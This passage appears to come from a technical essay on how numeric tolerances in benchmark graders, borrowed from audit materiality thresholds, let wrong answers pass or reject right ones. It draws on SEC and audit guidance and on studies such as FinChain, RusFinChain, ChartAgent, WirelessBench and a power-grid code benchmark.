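A grader that uses materiality as its tolerance marks both of the first two rows correct. The closest audit equivalent of a cell tolerance is the clearly trivial level. Even that could be too wide if an auditor set it by size alone. At 1% of materiality, it would be $4,821.35, and the sample workbook's missing invoice of $4,467.38 would fall below it.

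Some small errors are material because of what they change. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), guidance from staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a company whose errors overstate net income by 4%. Management and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because no item is more than 5% wrong. The SEC staff accept 5% as a first step but reject this reasoning, writing that relying only on a percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

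Their list of reasons why a small error may be material includes errors that:

- turn a loss into a profit, or the reverse
- hide a change in a trend
- affect whether the company meets the terms of a loan
- increase managers' pay, for example by triggering a bonus.

Suppose a loan requires the company in the sample workbook to earn at least $9.64 million before tax. The correct profit of $9,642,693 meets this condition. If the missing invoice lowers profit by its full amount, profit falls to $9,638,226 and the company appears to be in breach. The error is less than 0.05% of profit, yet it could change what the lender does. A grader can't detect this with a percentage tolerance but could check the loan condition in a separate cell.

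Experts discussing the bulletin 25 years later saw no need to change it, according to Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024).

### FinChain's 5% tolerance

*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) uses program templates to generate financial problems, such as compound-interest calculations, with step-by-step solutions. Its score compares both the wording and the numerical result of each step with the reference solution. A number matches if it is within 5% of the expected value. The same tolerance applies to the final answer, which counts for 10% of the score.

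Xie and colleagues chose a 5% tolerance to allow for rounding and for errors carried forward from earlier steps. They justify it by citing a website on audit thresholds, and write that auditors commonly set materiality at 5% to 10% of a base figure such as earnings and generally consider smaller deviations immaterial.

The 5% figure appears in the audit standards as an example for a whole company's profit. FinChain instead applies it to each number separately, which is far more lenient. In the sample workbook, 5% of revenue is $2,410,673. If revenue is too low by that much and costs stay the same, profit is 25% too low, which is five times materiality.

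The same 5% tolerance can also be stricter or looser depending on how a step expresses its result. If the correct growth rate is 5.37%, the tolerance accepts rates from about 5.10% to 5.64%. If the step instead gives a growth factor of 1.0537, the tolerance accepts factors from 1.0010 to 1.1064, or growth of about 0.1% to 10.6%.

A flat 5% tolerance accepts three of the sample workbook's wrong variants: the missing invoice, the growth rate of 0.0512 and the value per share of 41.50. It also rejects the balance check's harmless residue, as any purely relative tolerance would.

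Xie and colleagues compared different tolerances with human judgment. They collected 100 responses, from five models answering 20 questions each, and financial experts rated the quality of the reasoning from 1 to 5. For each tolerance, they calculated the Spearman correlation between their score at that tolerance and the experts' ratings. Spearman correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

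| Tolerance | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.54 |
| 1% | 0.60 |
| 3% | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.64 |
| 15% | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.59 |

The correlation is highest at a tolerance of 5%, but it stays between 0.59 and 0.64 from 1% to 75%. A tolerance of 75% does nearly as well as one of 1%, even though it would accept a profit of $2.5 million where the answer is $10 million.

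With only 100 responses, a correlation of 0.64 could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.75, a range that includes every correlation in the table. The differences between rows may be more precise because every row uses the same responses, but Xie and colleagues don't report a margin of error for them. They describe the variation as modest and conclude that their main findings don't depend on the exact tolerance.

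The experiment is therefore weak evidence for 5% in particular, and somewhat better evidence that allowing a small difference beats allowing none. It also measures agreement with ratings of reasoning, and the score gets much of its information from the wording of the steps. A spreadsheet grader that checks only the number in a cell lacks that information, so a 75% tolerance would do far more damage there.

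Two of Xie and colleagues' example errors are small enough to pass a 5% tolerance. In one, a model rounds 175.5 credits down to 175 before calculating a rebate, which makes the rebate about 0.3% too low.

In the other case, the model multiplies 3,592,610.3 by 1.8632 and gets $6,693,751.51, which is correct to the cent. The paper calls the multiplication incorrect and says the answer should be about $6.68 million. Rounding the factor to 1.86 would give about that amount, so the 0.2% difference may come from rounding in the reference solution. A tolerance for this kind of difference is reasonable, but it could be much narrower than 5%.

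### RusFinChain's graded credit

Arabov (2026), in *RusFinChain*, adapts the idea to 5,280 problems in Russian. A final answer passes within 5%, and one version of the step score accepts intermediate results within 15%. Arabov also offers graded credit, which falls smoothly as the error grows:

credit = exp(−δ² / (2σ²))

Here δ is the difference between the two numbers as a fraction of the larger one, and σ controls how quickly the credit falls. Arabov sets σ to 0.15 for intermediate steps and 0.05 for final answers.

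| Difference | Credit for a step | Credit for a final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 15% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.14 | 0.00 |

(Arabov gives 0.11 for a step that is 30% off, but the formula gives 0.14.)

Arabov justifies the setting for steps by writing that preliminary analyses commonly accept differences of 10% to 20%, and cites ISA 320. Neither the 2010 international text nor the 2025 UK text contains those percentages or discusses steps within a calculation. Auditors use a lower threshold for individual accounts than for the financial statements as a whole, which would support a stricter limit for steps than for the final result.

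Arabov cites ISA 320 and AS 2105 for the 5% tolerance on final answers. ISA 320 gives 5% only as an example for pre-tax profit, and AS 2105 gives no percentage.

Graded credit avoids a sudden drop from full marks to none, so an answer 5.1% off scores almost the same as one 4.9% off. But credit still depends on the error's size relative to the cell's value. With the final-answer setting, the sample workbook's missing invoice earns 0.999998 of full credit, the wrong value per share 0.98 and the wrong growth rate 0.65. The balance check's harmless residue earns almost nothing, because any nonzero number differs from zero by 100%.

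One of Arabov's own examples shows how a wrong method can produce a nearly correct answer. The problem asks for an investor's real return when the investment earns 12.33% and inflation is 4.55%. The correct calculation is:

1.1233 / 1.0455 − 1 = 7.44%

A model subtracted inflation from the return instead and got 7.78%, which is about 4.6% too high. This answer would pass under the benchmark's published rule, although Arabov's table lists it as a fail.

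The relative error of this shortcut equals the inflation rate. If n is the return and i is inflation, the shortcut gives n − i, while the correct answer is (n − i) / (1 + i), so the shortcut is too large by a factor of 1 + i. A 5% tolerance therefore accepts the wrong formula when inflation is 5% or less and rejects the same wrong formula when inflation is higher.

In another example from the same table, the model makes an arithmetic slip and gives the tax as 25,705 roubles instead of 25,805.26, which is 0.4% too low. This would also pass with a 5% tolerance, although the table marks it as a fail.

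A wide tolerance can hide errors in the expected values as well. In a sample problem, 50,000 roubles earn 7.5% a year, compounded quarterly, for two years. Arabov's expected answer is 58,123.45, but the formula in the solution gives 58,011.08. The difference is about 0.2%, so a correct answer passes under a wide tolerance and nobody has a reason to check the expected one.

Arabov reports that graded step scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.47 to 0.48 with correct final answers, compared with 0.39 for the version with a fixed 15% limit. However, the benchmark's own 5% rule determines which answers count as correct. Arabov hasn't yet tested the scores against human judgment but describes a pilot study with three financial experts as under way.

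### From a profit threshold to a cell tolerance

Both benchmarks take a percentage from auditing and apply it to every number. A method closer to auditing would set one limit for the result that readers use, then derive tolerances from it for the cells that affect that result.

Let T be the largest acceptable error in this key output, and s the amount by which the output changes when a cell goes up by one unit. The tolerance for the cell is:

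a = T / |s|

To find s, the grader can change the cell slightly in a copy of the reference workbook, recalculate, and divide the change in the output by the change in the cell. This works well if the output changes roughly in proportion to the cell. Otherwise, the grader can increase the change to the cell until the output reaches the limit.

Suppose the key output in the sample workbook is pre-tax profit and T is the performance materiality of $361,601.01. If an error in revenue doesn't affect costs, every missing dollar of revenue lowers profit by a dollar, so s is 1. The tolerance on revenue is then $361,601.01, or 0.75% of revenue. Multiplying the percentages gives the same result, because 5% × 20% × 75% is 0.75%.

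If costs grow in line with revenue and the margin stays at 20%, each percentage point added to the growth rate raises next year's profit by $96,426.93. With the same T, the tolerance is 361,601.01 / 96,426.93, or 3.75 percentage points, so any growth rate from 1.62% to 9.12% would pass.

The wrong formula gives 5.12% instead of 5.37%, a difference of 0.25 percentage points. The tolerance is fifteen times that difference, so the wrong formula passes. If costs are fixed instead, each percentage point of growth adds $482,134.67 to profit and the tolerance shrinks to 0.75 points, which still accepts the wrong formula.

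The value per share can be treated as its own key output. Applying the same 5% and 75% to it allows a difference of $1.57. This borrows only the percentages, since the audit standards don't set an amount for share valuations. No other cell depends on the balance check, so its s is zero and the formula sets no limit for it.

| Cell | Tolerance | Harmless variant | Wrong variant |
|---|---|---|---|
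| Revenue | 361,601.01 | Passes | Passes |
| Growth rate | 0.0375 | Passes | Passes |
| Value per share | 1.57 | Passes | Passes |
| Balance check | No limit | Passes | Passes |

All four wrong variants pass, which is worse than under any of the earlier rules. The balance check catches nothing because it is there to reveal errors, not to feed into profit. A designer who uses this method has to give cells like this a separate limit, such as half a cent.

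The result for revenue depends heavily on the profit margin. At a 5% margin, the tolerance falls to 0.19% of revenue, and at 1% it falls to 0.0375%. The missing invoice causes a failure only if the margin is below about 0.25%. A company with no profit would have a tolerance of zero, which is one reason auditors switch to another base figure when profit is unusually low.

### Sharing the allowance among cells

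If a grader gives every cell the full allowance, several errors can each pass but together exceed it. Auditors have the same problem with small misstatements, so they lower the threshold. A grader can go further and divide the allowance among the cells.

With n cells, an equal split gives each one:

a = T / (n × |s|)

The combined effect then stays within T even if every error pushes profit in the same direction, as long as profit responds in proportion to each cell. This is very cautious when there are many cells, because unrelated errors usually cancel out in part. A square-root split takes that into account:

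a = T / (√n × |s|)

| Cells that share the allowance | Revenue, equal split | Revenue, square-root split | Growth rate, equal split | Growth rate, square-root split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $361,601 | $361,601 | 3.75 points | 3.75 points |
| 25 | $14,464 | $72,320 | 0.15 points | 0.75 points |
| 100 | $3,616 | $36,160 | 0.0375 points | 0.375 points |

The square-root split assumes that errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. If they are also spread evenly over each cell's allowance, the combined error in a large model exceeds performance materiality about 8% of the time and full materiality about 2% of the time. If one bad assumption pushes 100 cells to their limits in the same direction, the combined error is ten times the intended limit, or $3.6 million.

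With an equal split among 100 cells, the grader judges both revenue and growth correctly. The missing invoice exceeds its limit of $3,616, the error in the wrong growth rate exceeds its limit of 0.0375 percentage points, and both harmless variants pass. This is luck, because the limits depend on the number of cells. The missing invoice would pass if the model had 80 cells, and the harmless growth rate of 5.4%, which is off by 0.03 points, would fail if it had more than 125.

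The number of cells is a poor guide to how accurate any one of them should be. Listing costs by month instead of by year multiplies the number of cost cells by twelve, so the equal split tightens the limit on revenue. The square-root split also tightens it, but more slowly, and wouldn't catch the missing invoice in a model with fewer than 6,552 cells.

The designer also has to decide which cells get a share of the allowance. If revenue is too low by $1,000, gross profit and pre-tax profit may be too low by the same $1,000. Giving all three cells a share counts one error three times. It is better to divide the allowance among cells where a separate error can begin, such as typed inputs and formulas that the agent wrote, and recalculate the rest from the accepted inputs.

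Neither split comes from the audit standards. The FRC leaves performance materiality to the auditor's judgment, informed by knowledge of the company and by errors found in earlier audits. An experienced reviewer would probably use similar judgment with a workbook and set tighter tolerances where agents often make mistakes.

### Where the method is useful

The best argument for working backwards from a key output is that some cells affect that output much more than others. The terminal value, for example, depends on a discount rate of 8.47% and long-term growth of 2.5%. If the terminal value may be off by 3.75%, the discount rate can be only about 0.22 percentage points too low or 0.23 points too high. A flat relative tolerance of 3.75% on the rate would allow an error of 0.32 points, enough to lower the terminal value by 5%.

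By contrast, if office supplies cost $20,000 a year, a 50% error in that figure changes the sample workbook's profit by only 0.1%. A reviewer with an hour to review a failed workbook should check the discount rate first. The method ranks cells in this order automatically, and it works across different units because it converts every error into its effect on the same output.

The audit approach also suits cells that contain estimates. For example, several estimates of a company's future spending on warranty repairs could be reasonable. Under PCAOB rules, a reasonable estimate that follows accounting requirements ordinarily isn't a misstatement, even if it differs from the auditor's best estimate. If the evidence supports a range and the company's figure is outside it, the auditor measures the misstatement from the nearest end of the range.

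A grader could do the same. Suppose reasonable warranty costs run from $1.8 million to $2.2 million. An agent that enters $2.1 million passes, and one that enters $2.3 million is off by $100,000, measured from the top of the range, rather than by $300,000 from the middle. The range should come from the evidence about repairs, because 5% of profit would give every estimate in the workbook a range of similar width, however uncertain the estimate is.

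The PCAOB also asks auditors to look for bias when each estimate is reasonable but all of them push profit in the same direction. A grader that checks each cell separately can't detect this pattern, but a program that adds up the signed effects on profit could flag it for a reviewer.

### Why it is a poor pass mark for formulas

Once a spreadsheet task gives the inputs and the method, most cells have one correct value and are not estimates. If the growth rate works out to 5.37%, for example, 5.12% is wrong. The SEC's list of reasons why a small error may be material begins with whether the item can be measured precisely or is an estimate. The FRC similarly separates factual misstatements, about which there is no doubt, from differences of judgment. Under that distinction, a wrong formula causes a factual misstatement.

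Auditors tolerate small errors partly because they can't check everything and because companies may have to spend a lot to find and correct them. But the SEC writes that leaving a known error in the books is unlikely to be reasonable if correcting it costs little. Fixing a formula takes almost no effort, and an automatic grader can compare every cell in a workbook with hardly any extra effort, so the practical reasons for accepting immaterial errors mostly don't apply to grading spreadsheets.

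A small error can also be a sign of a larger problem. The PCAOB tells auditors not to assume that an error is isolated, and the FRC gives the example of a faulty valuation method that a company has applied widely. The FRC also lists use of the wrong accounting policy as a reason to treat a small misstatement as material, if its effect is likely to grow. The shortcut for real returns fits this description, since it is about 4.6% off in Arabov's example but would be 20% off if inflation were 20%.

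Using the cash flow from one year too early lowers the terminal value by 2.44%, so the mistake passes a 3.75% limit. An agent that makes it has misunderstood which year the formula needs, and the same mistake would produce a larger error in a model with faster growth. If the test is meant to show whether an agent can build a valuation, this workbook should fail.

Benchmark tasks also rarely specify who will use the workbook or what decision depends on it. The growth rate might go into a slide that affects no decision or into a bonus calculation with a cut-off at 5.2%. Auditors, by contrast, base materiality on what users of a company's accounts need to know, and they lower it for sensitive items such as directors' pay.

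The SEC's bulletin has a narrow purpose. The Federal Register version (1999) adds that it isn't definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts, such as assessing auditors' independence. Grading a model's arithmetic is considerably further from the bulletin's purpose than that example is.

### Weighting errors by their effect

Materiality works better as a measure of how serious an error is. The grader first decides whether each cell is right, using a narrow tolerance that covers binary arithmetic and permitted rounding. It then estimates how much each wrong cell changes the key output and divides this by materiality:

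weight = |x − e| × |s| / M

M is the full materiality of $482,134.67. The lower performance threshold isn't needed here, because the grader can add up the errors it finds instead of leaving room for them. With the same assumptions about costs as before, the results are:

| Value in the cell | Effect on profit | Share of materiality |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of 0.054 (harmless) | $2,893 | 0.6% |
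| Revenue without the invoice | $4,467 | 0.9% |
| Growth rate of 0.0512 (wrong formula) | $24,107 | 5.0% |
| Growth rate of 0.537 (misplaced decimal point) | $4,660,314 | 967% |

The first two rows show why the weight can't replace the narrow tolerance. The task allows rounding the growth rate, but this affects profit almost as much as mistakenly leaving out the invoice, so no threshold on profit reliably separates the two. The weight is useful for comparing the three real errors, because it shows that a misplaced decimal point is far worse than a wrong formula whose result happens to be close.

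Weighting each original error by its effect on the result, relative to materiality, would improve on counting mismatched cells. If an early error changes 200 later cells, a count penalizes the workbook heavily even if profit barely changes, while a weight counts the error only once. Weighting would also catch the $80 million valuation replaced with zero, which can pass under the allowance in *RubricCraft*. With materiality at 5% of the valuation, or $4 million, that error has a weight of 20.

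A benchmark should report the weights alongside the pass rate rather than subtract them from a score of 100%. Subtracting them would lower an agent's score by less than one percentage point for the missing invoice, almost hiding the mistake again. A separate figure lets readers distinguish an agent that makes many small errors from one that makes a few serious ones.

The grader should also add up the absolute values of the effects so that positive and negative ones don't cancel. The FRC and the SEC warn against offsetting and give the same example, in which a company overstates its revenue and its expenses by equal amounts. If an agent adds $600,000 to each, profit is still correct, but each error has a weight of 1.24 and the accounts are materially wrong.

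## Benchmarks scored again at different tolerances

Auditors and MedPhysBench both set a tolerance before grading answers. A benchmark designer can also score finished answers at several tolerances and compare the results. Four recent studies did this, and a fifth measured how often an error detector misses wrong values that are within 5% of the correct ones. The five studies cover questions about charts, financial rules and company filings, and calculations for wireless networks and power grids, but none grades spreadsheet cells.

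### The two error rates

Suppose someone already knows which answers in a test are right and which are wrong. For a tolerance t, let R(t) be the share of right answers that lie within t of the expected value, and W(t) the share of wrong answers that do. The grader's error rates are:

false-failure rate = 1 − R(t)

false-pass rate = W(t)

A wider tolerance accepts everything that a narrower one accepts, and usually more. Widening the tolerance can therefore only lower the false-failure rate and raise the false-pass rate, or leave either unchanged.

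The tolerance is easy to choose if there is a gap between harmless differences and real errors. For example, if every right answer is within 0.1% of the expected value and every wrong one is more than 2% away, any tolerance from 0.1% to 2% will grade all the answers correctly.

In the sample workbook, a relative tolerance between about 0.0000008% and 0.0093% works for the revenue cell, and one between 0.56% and 4.7% works for the growth rate. These ranges don't overlap, so no single relative tolerance suits both cells.

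Sometimes harmless differences and real errors overlap within one kind of answer. Here is an invented test with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones:

| Difference from the expected value | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 480 | 4 |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | 90 | 8 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 20 | 12 |
| 1% to 5% | 10 | 60 |
| More than 5% | 0 | 316 |

Every tolerance now makes some mistakes:

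| Tolerance | False-failure rate | False-pass rate | Wrong verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 1% | 124 | 48.4% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 3% | 42 | 58.2% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 6% | 34 | 61.4% |
| 5% | 0% | 21% | 84 | 68.4% |

The correct score is 60%. A tolerance of 1% gives the closest score, partly because its 10 false failures cancel out some of its 24 false passes.

### Weighing the two costs

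The tolerance with the fewest wrong verdicts is the best choice only if both kinds of mistake cost the same. If a person reviews every failed workbook, a false failure might cost ten minutes, while a false pass might go straight to a client. Let c_F be the cost of a false failure and c_P the cost of a false pass. With N_R right answers and N_W wrong ones, the total cost is:

c_F × N_R × (1 − R(t)) + c_P × N_W × W(t)

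The designer calculates this for each tolerance and picks the lowest. It is also possible to go step by step. Widening the tolerance is worthwhile if:

extra right answers accepted / extra wrong answers accepted > c_P / c_F

| Step | Extra right answers | Extra wrong answers | Worthwhile if a false pass costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.5% | 90 | 8 | 11 false failures |
| 0.5% to 1% | 20 | 12 | 1.7 false failures |
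| 1% to 5% | 10 | 60 | a sixth of a false failure |

If a false pass is three times as bad as a false failure, the designer should widen the tolerance to 0.5% and no further. Widening it to 5% makes sense only if false passes hardly matter.

The best tolerance also depends on the model being graded. Suppose a weaker model gets 200 answers right and 800 wrong, with differences spread in the same proportions as before. A tolerance of 1% gives about 51 wrong verdicts and 0.5% gives 34, so the narrower one is better even if wrongly accepting an answer and wrongly rejecting one count equally. A benchmark has to use the same rule for both models, so the rule can't be ideal for each.

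### What a score can't reveal

If p is the share of answers that are really right, the score at tolerance t is:

p × R(t) + (1 − p) × W(t)

A wider tolerance can raise the score by accepting right answers that were previously rejected, by accepting wrong answers, or both. In the invented test, going from 0.5% to 1% raises the score by 3.2 points, of which 2 come from right answers and 1.2 from wrong ones. Someone has to check the answers to find this split, because the total score doesn't show it.

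Under this formula, the model with the higher p always scores higher if R and W are the same for every model and right answers are more likely to pass than wrong ones. Changing the tolerance can therefore change the ranking only if models differ in how far their answers fall from the expected values. When the tolerance is widened, a trailing model overtakes the leader if it gains more passing answers than the leader does, by a margin larger than the original lead.

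Three of the studies report scores at different tolerances without checking which of the changed verdicts were correct. FinChain's comparison of tolerances is similarly limited because it measured agreement with experts' ratings of the reasoning.

### Six tolerances for reading charts

*ChartAgent* (Srishankar, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that answers questions about charts by measuring them. The system finds the axes, locates a bar or a slice, and converts pixels into values. It was tested on ChartBench, which has 3,800 questions, most of them about charts without printed values. Reading such a chart always requires some estimation, and most work in this field allows an error of 5%.

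The model GPT-4o first put each answer and its expected value into a common format, and a program then compared the numbers. Srishankar and colleagues scored eleven systems at six relative tolerances. These are five of them, with scores in percent:

| System | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartAgent | 40.2 | 59.8 | 67.8 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o | 39.2 | 42.1 | 46.5 | 54.5 | 57.8 | 63.5 |
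| GPT-4o mini | 30.4 | 33.4 | 35.7 | 44.0 | 45.4 | 51.1 |
| TinyChart | 24.8 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 52.6 |
| DePlot | 26.0 | 31.2 | 34.9 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 43.2 |

ChartAgent ranks first at every tolerance, which Srishankar and colleagues take as evidence that its advantage doesn't depend much on the usual 5%. That is true of its rank, but its lead over GPT-4o is less than one point at 0.1% and between 16 and 21 points from 1% upward.

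The difference probably comes from charts without printed values, where ChartAgent measures pixels and often gets a value that is close but not exact. It sends charts with printed values straight to GPT-4o, its underlying model, so the two should do about equally well on those. When the tolerance rises from 0.1% to 1%, ChartAgent gains almost 20 points and GPT-4o gains 3, so scoring only at 0.1% would hide most of the benefit of measuring.

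The order of the lower-ranked models changes with the tolerance. TinyChart, a small model trained on charts, ranks last of the eleven at 0.1% and 1%, but eighth at 3%, 10% and 15%. GPT-4o mini drops from seventh to tenth over the same range.

The 5% scores may come from a separate run, or from a separate round of formatting by GPT-4o. DePlot's score falls by a point when the tolerance widens from 5% to 10%, which can't happen if the same rule grades the same answers. All ten of ChartAgent's competitors also gain 6 to 11 points between 3% and 5%, then much less between 5% and 10%, although the second step is wider. Even without the 5% column, TinyChart and GPT-4o mini change places in the ranking.

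### Strict and tiered scoring for wireless networks

*WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on 3,392 tasks about wireless networks, such as calculating a channel's capacity or allocating bandwidth to a user. A numeric answer gets full credit if it is within 1% of the expected value, 0.9 within 5% and 0.7 within 10%. An answer in the wrong unit gets no credit, even if the number matches.

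They then scored five of their systems again, accepting only relative errors of up to 0.1%:

| System | Tiered score | Strict score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark team's own system, with tools | 84.64 | 79.05 | 5.59 |
| AFlow (an automatically designed agent) | 73.29 | 66.61 | 6.68 |
| GPT-4o, five attempts combined | 69.46 | 53.14 | 16.32 |
| GPT-4o | 68.00 | 51.82 | 16.18 |
| ADAS (an automatically designed agent) | 62.32 | 52.07 | 10.25 |

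The team's own system can run Python code and convert units with a program, so most of its numbers are nearly exact. GPT-4o has to do the arithmetic itself. Strict scoring widens the gap between them from 16.64 points to 27.23. In the chart results, the system with tools benefited from a wider tolerance instead, because its tools measured values and so produced approximate answers.

Strict scoring also puts ADAS slightly ahead of GPT-4o, by 0.25 points, although it is almost 6 points behind under tiered scoring. (The published table still ranks GPT-4o higher in both columns, which contradicts its own scores.)

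Tong and colleagues describe the points that GPT-4o regains under tiered scoring as "benign approximation". They may be right about many of these points, but they didn't check the answers that earned them. An answer 8% off gets 0.7 whether the model rounded too early or used a slightly wrong formula. The sample workbook's wrong growth rate, 4.7% too low, would get 0.9. Their analysis of GPT-4o's mistakes covers answers the benchmark had marked wrong, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers received credit. The comparison also changes both the width of the tolerance and the use of partial credit. Tong and colleagues plan to test more thresholds.

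One of the benchmark's safeguards could mark correct answers wrong. Before applying the tolerance, the grader gives zero to any answer with a different power of ten from the expected value. This is meant to catch answers that are ten or a thousand times too large. Taken literally, the rule also rejects 999 when the expected value is 1,000. The two differ by only 0.1%, but 999 is 9.99 × 10² and 1,000 is 1 × 10³. Checking whether the ratio of the two numbers is near 10, 100 or 1,000 would avoid this.

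### A tolerance written into a judge's instructions

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. A small language model, phi4-mini, judged the answers to 344 of them, and a program graded the rest, which were yes-or-no questions. The judge's instructions told it to accept rounding within 1%. Pall then ran the same judge on the same answers twice more, once with a limit of 0.1% and once requiring exact numbers. These are the scores of five models, with the published ranks in brackets:

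| Model | Exact | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96.80 (1) | 95.81 (1) | 93.10 (6) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 95.57 (2) | 94.58 (4) | 92.36 (7) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 94.33 (3) | 93.60 (5) | 88.67 (10) |
| Mistral-7B | 89.41 (6) | 88.92 (9) | 91.38 (8) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.68 (7) | 87.68 (10) | 87.19 (11) |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill drops from second to fourth, then to seventh. Pall reports that seven of the twelve models move by at least four ranks and concludes that changing a single number in the judge's instructions can reorder a leaderboard.

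Part of this movement comes from how the table counts ties. At the exact setting, five models share second place and the next model is ranked third, so the lowest rank is seventh. At 1% there are fewer ties and the lowest rank is eleventh. Gemma 3 4B is last at all three settings but still counts as one of the seven models that moved. If a five-way tie for second used up five places, LLaMA-3.3-70B would go from seventh to eleventh, a drop of four places instead of seven. DeepSeek-R1-Distill would go from second to sixth to seventh across the three settings.

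The models are also close together. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's five-rank drop is a loss of 13 answers out of 406.

A more serious problem is that eleven of the twelve models score lower when the judge may accept differences of 1% than when it must require exact numbers. Loosening a numeric rule can't lower a score, because every exact match is also within 1%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the judge ran at its most predictable setting each time. More likely, rewording the instruction changed how the judge treated answers in general. About three-quarters of the questions it judged asked about rules and dates rather than calculations.

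The study is therefore good evidence that a language model's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions, but weak evidence about the effect of a 1% tolerance. Srishankar and colleagues avoided this problem by having a language model format the numbers and a program compare them. They found that language models apply a 5% limit inconsistently.

Pall checked by hand 174 verdicts on which phi4-mini and a second judge disagreed and 64 on which they agreed. The human reviewer agreed with phi4-mini on 43.1% of the disputed verdicts. But this review covered only the judge with the 1% instruction, so it doesn't show whether the stricter versions were more accurate.

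### Checking what the tolerance let through

In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) checked verdicts on answers inside and outside the tolerance. Their benchmark has 2,000 tasks in which a model writes a Python program to simulate a power grid and report one result, such as the lowest voltage after a line fails. Whole numbers and true-or-false results must match exactly. Other numbers may differ by a relative 1%, with an absolute tolerance of 0.001.

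The researchers checked whether 610 programs with matching results had carried out the requested analysis. Automatic checks compared each program's grid, changes to the grid and type of simulation with those in the reference program. Two power engineers independently reviewed every flagged program, and the researchers examined the rest. After they removed cases where the question was faulty, 572 programs remained, of which 143 had reached a matching number through the wrong analysis.

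In one example, the task calls for a simplified "DC" calculation. The program sets an option for this that the software ignores, so the software runs the full "AC" calculation instead. The two results can be close enough to match.

Wu and colleagues then reduced both tolerances to a tenth of their size, 0.1% and 0.0001, and counted what changed:

| Programs | Wrong analyses now rejected | Right analyses now rejected | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
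|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, given documentation and repair help | 34 of 84 | 5 of 291 | 22.4% → 14.9% |
| Commercial models, given the same help | 1 of 7 | 1 of 46 | 13.2% → 11.8% |
| Open models, given only error messages | 17 of 52 | 1 of 92 | 36.1% → 27.8% |

In total, the narrower tolerance removed 52 false passes and caused 7 false failures. Narrowing was therefore worthwhile unless one false failure is more than about seven times as bad as one false pass.

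The last column shows the false-acceptance rate, which is Wu and colleagues' term for the share of accepted programs that are wrong. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong programs that the grader accepts. In the invented test, a tolerance of 1% has a false-pass rate of 6% but a false-acceptance rate of 3.9% (24 of 614 accepted answers). The false-acceptance rate matters most to someone who wants to use an accepted answer, and it depends on how many wrong answers the model produces.

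The sample included a larger share of programs from weak models than the benchmark as a whole. After correcting for this, Wu and colleagues estimate that the false-acceptance rate for open models with help falls from 18.5% to 12.0%.

Even so, 91 of the 143 wrong analyses still matched at the narrower tolerance. Some had results that must match exactly, so changing the tolerance couldn't affect them. Others left out a requested change that had little or no effect on the reported number. Wu and colleagues count such a program as wrong even if the number is unaffected. A grader has to check the program itself to catch these mistakes, just as it has to check the formula to catch a wrong one that returns 0.0537.

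Weak models benefited most from these false passes. Among the open models with help, 43% of accepted programs from the smallest models were wrong, compared with 15% from the strongest group, so the scores understate the gap between the two groups.

The same problem can hide an improvement. In each of 170 pairs of programs, the same model had solved the same task with and without the extra documentation. Both results matched, so the numeric grader gave both programs the same mark. The review found the wrong analysis in 34.1% of the programs written without the documentation and in 12.4% of those written with it.

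### Checking what the tolerance kept out

Wu and colleagues also examined 100 programs that had run without crashing but returned a number that didn't match:

| Finding | Programs |
|---|---|
| Real error | 89 |
| Correct analysis, but a problem with how the program presented its result | 8 |
| Ambiguous question | 3 |

With a sample this small, the true share of presentation problems could be from about 4% to 15%. The sample also wasn't proportional to the benchmark, so Wu and colleagues don't use it to correct any scores.

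These eight false failures came from how the programs presented their results, so a wider tolerance would be the wrong remedy. As with the formatting failures that Gupta and Joshi describe, improving how the grader reads answers would help more.

The two reviews together support a tolerance narrower than 1% for this benchmark. Narrowing it removed many more wrong programs than right ones, and few of the programs rejected at 1% were right. But Wu and colleagues tested only two settings, so the best tolerance could be between them or below 0.1%. Their tasks also give every model the same exact inputs and let a computer do the arithmetic, which keeps harmless differences small. A 0.1% tolerance would reject more right answers on a spreadsheet task that allows rounded inputs.

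### Errors within 5% of the truth

A false-pass rate depends on how large the errors in the test are relative to the expected values, as Xin's off-by-one answers showed. If most of the errors are large, a loose grader can look reliable.

In *FinGround*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report results for small errors separately. Their system checks AI-written answers about company filings by splitting each answer into claims, comparing them with the filing and flagging those it can't support. They tested it on 1,200 answers that three financial experts had labelled claim by claim.

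The detector found 90.2% of the false claims overall, but only 71.4% of those with a wrong value within 5% of the true one. Guo and colleagues didn't vary a tolerance here, because a trained language model makes the final decision. A grader with a 5% tolerance would miss all of these small errors, and one with a 1% tolerance would miss only those within 1%. A spreadsheet grader can do much better than this detector on small errors, since it doesn't have to work out from a sentence which number to compare.

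About half of the detector's false alarms involved hedged wording such as "approximately" or "roughly", where the writer had deliberately given a less precise figure. Another 31% involved figures that a company had later restated, so two filings gave different values for the same item. A wider tolerance might help with the first group, but grading the second correctly requires knowing which filing the question refers to.

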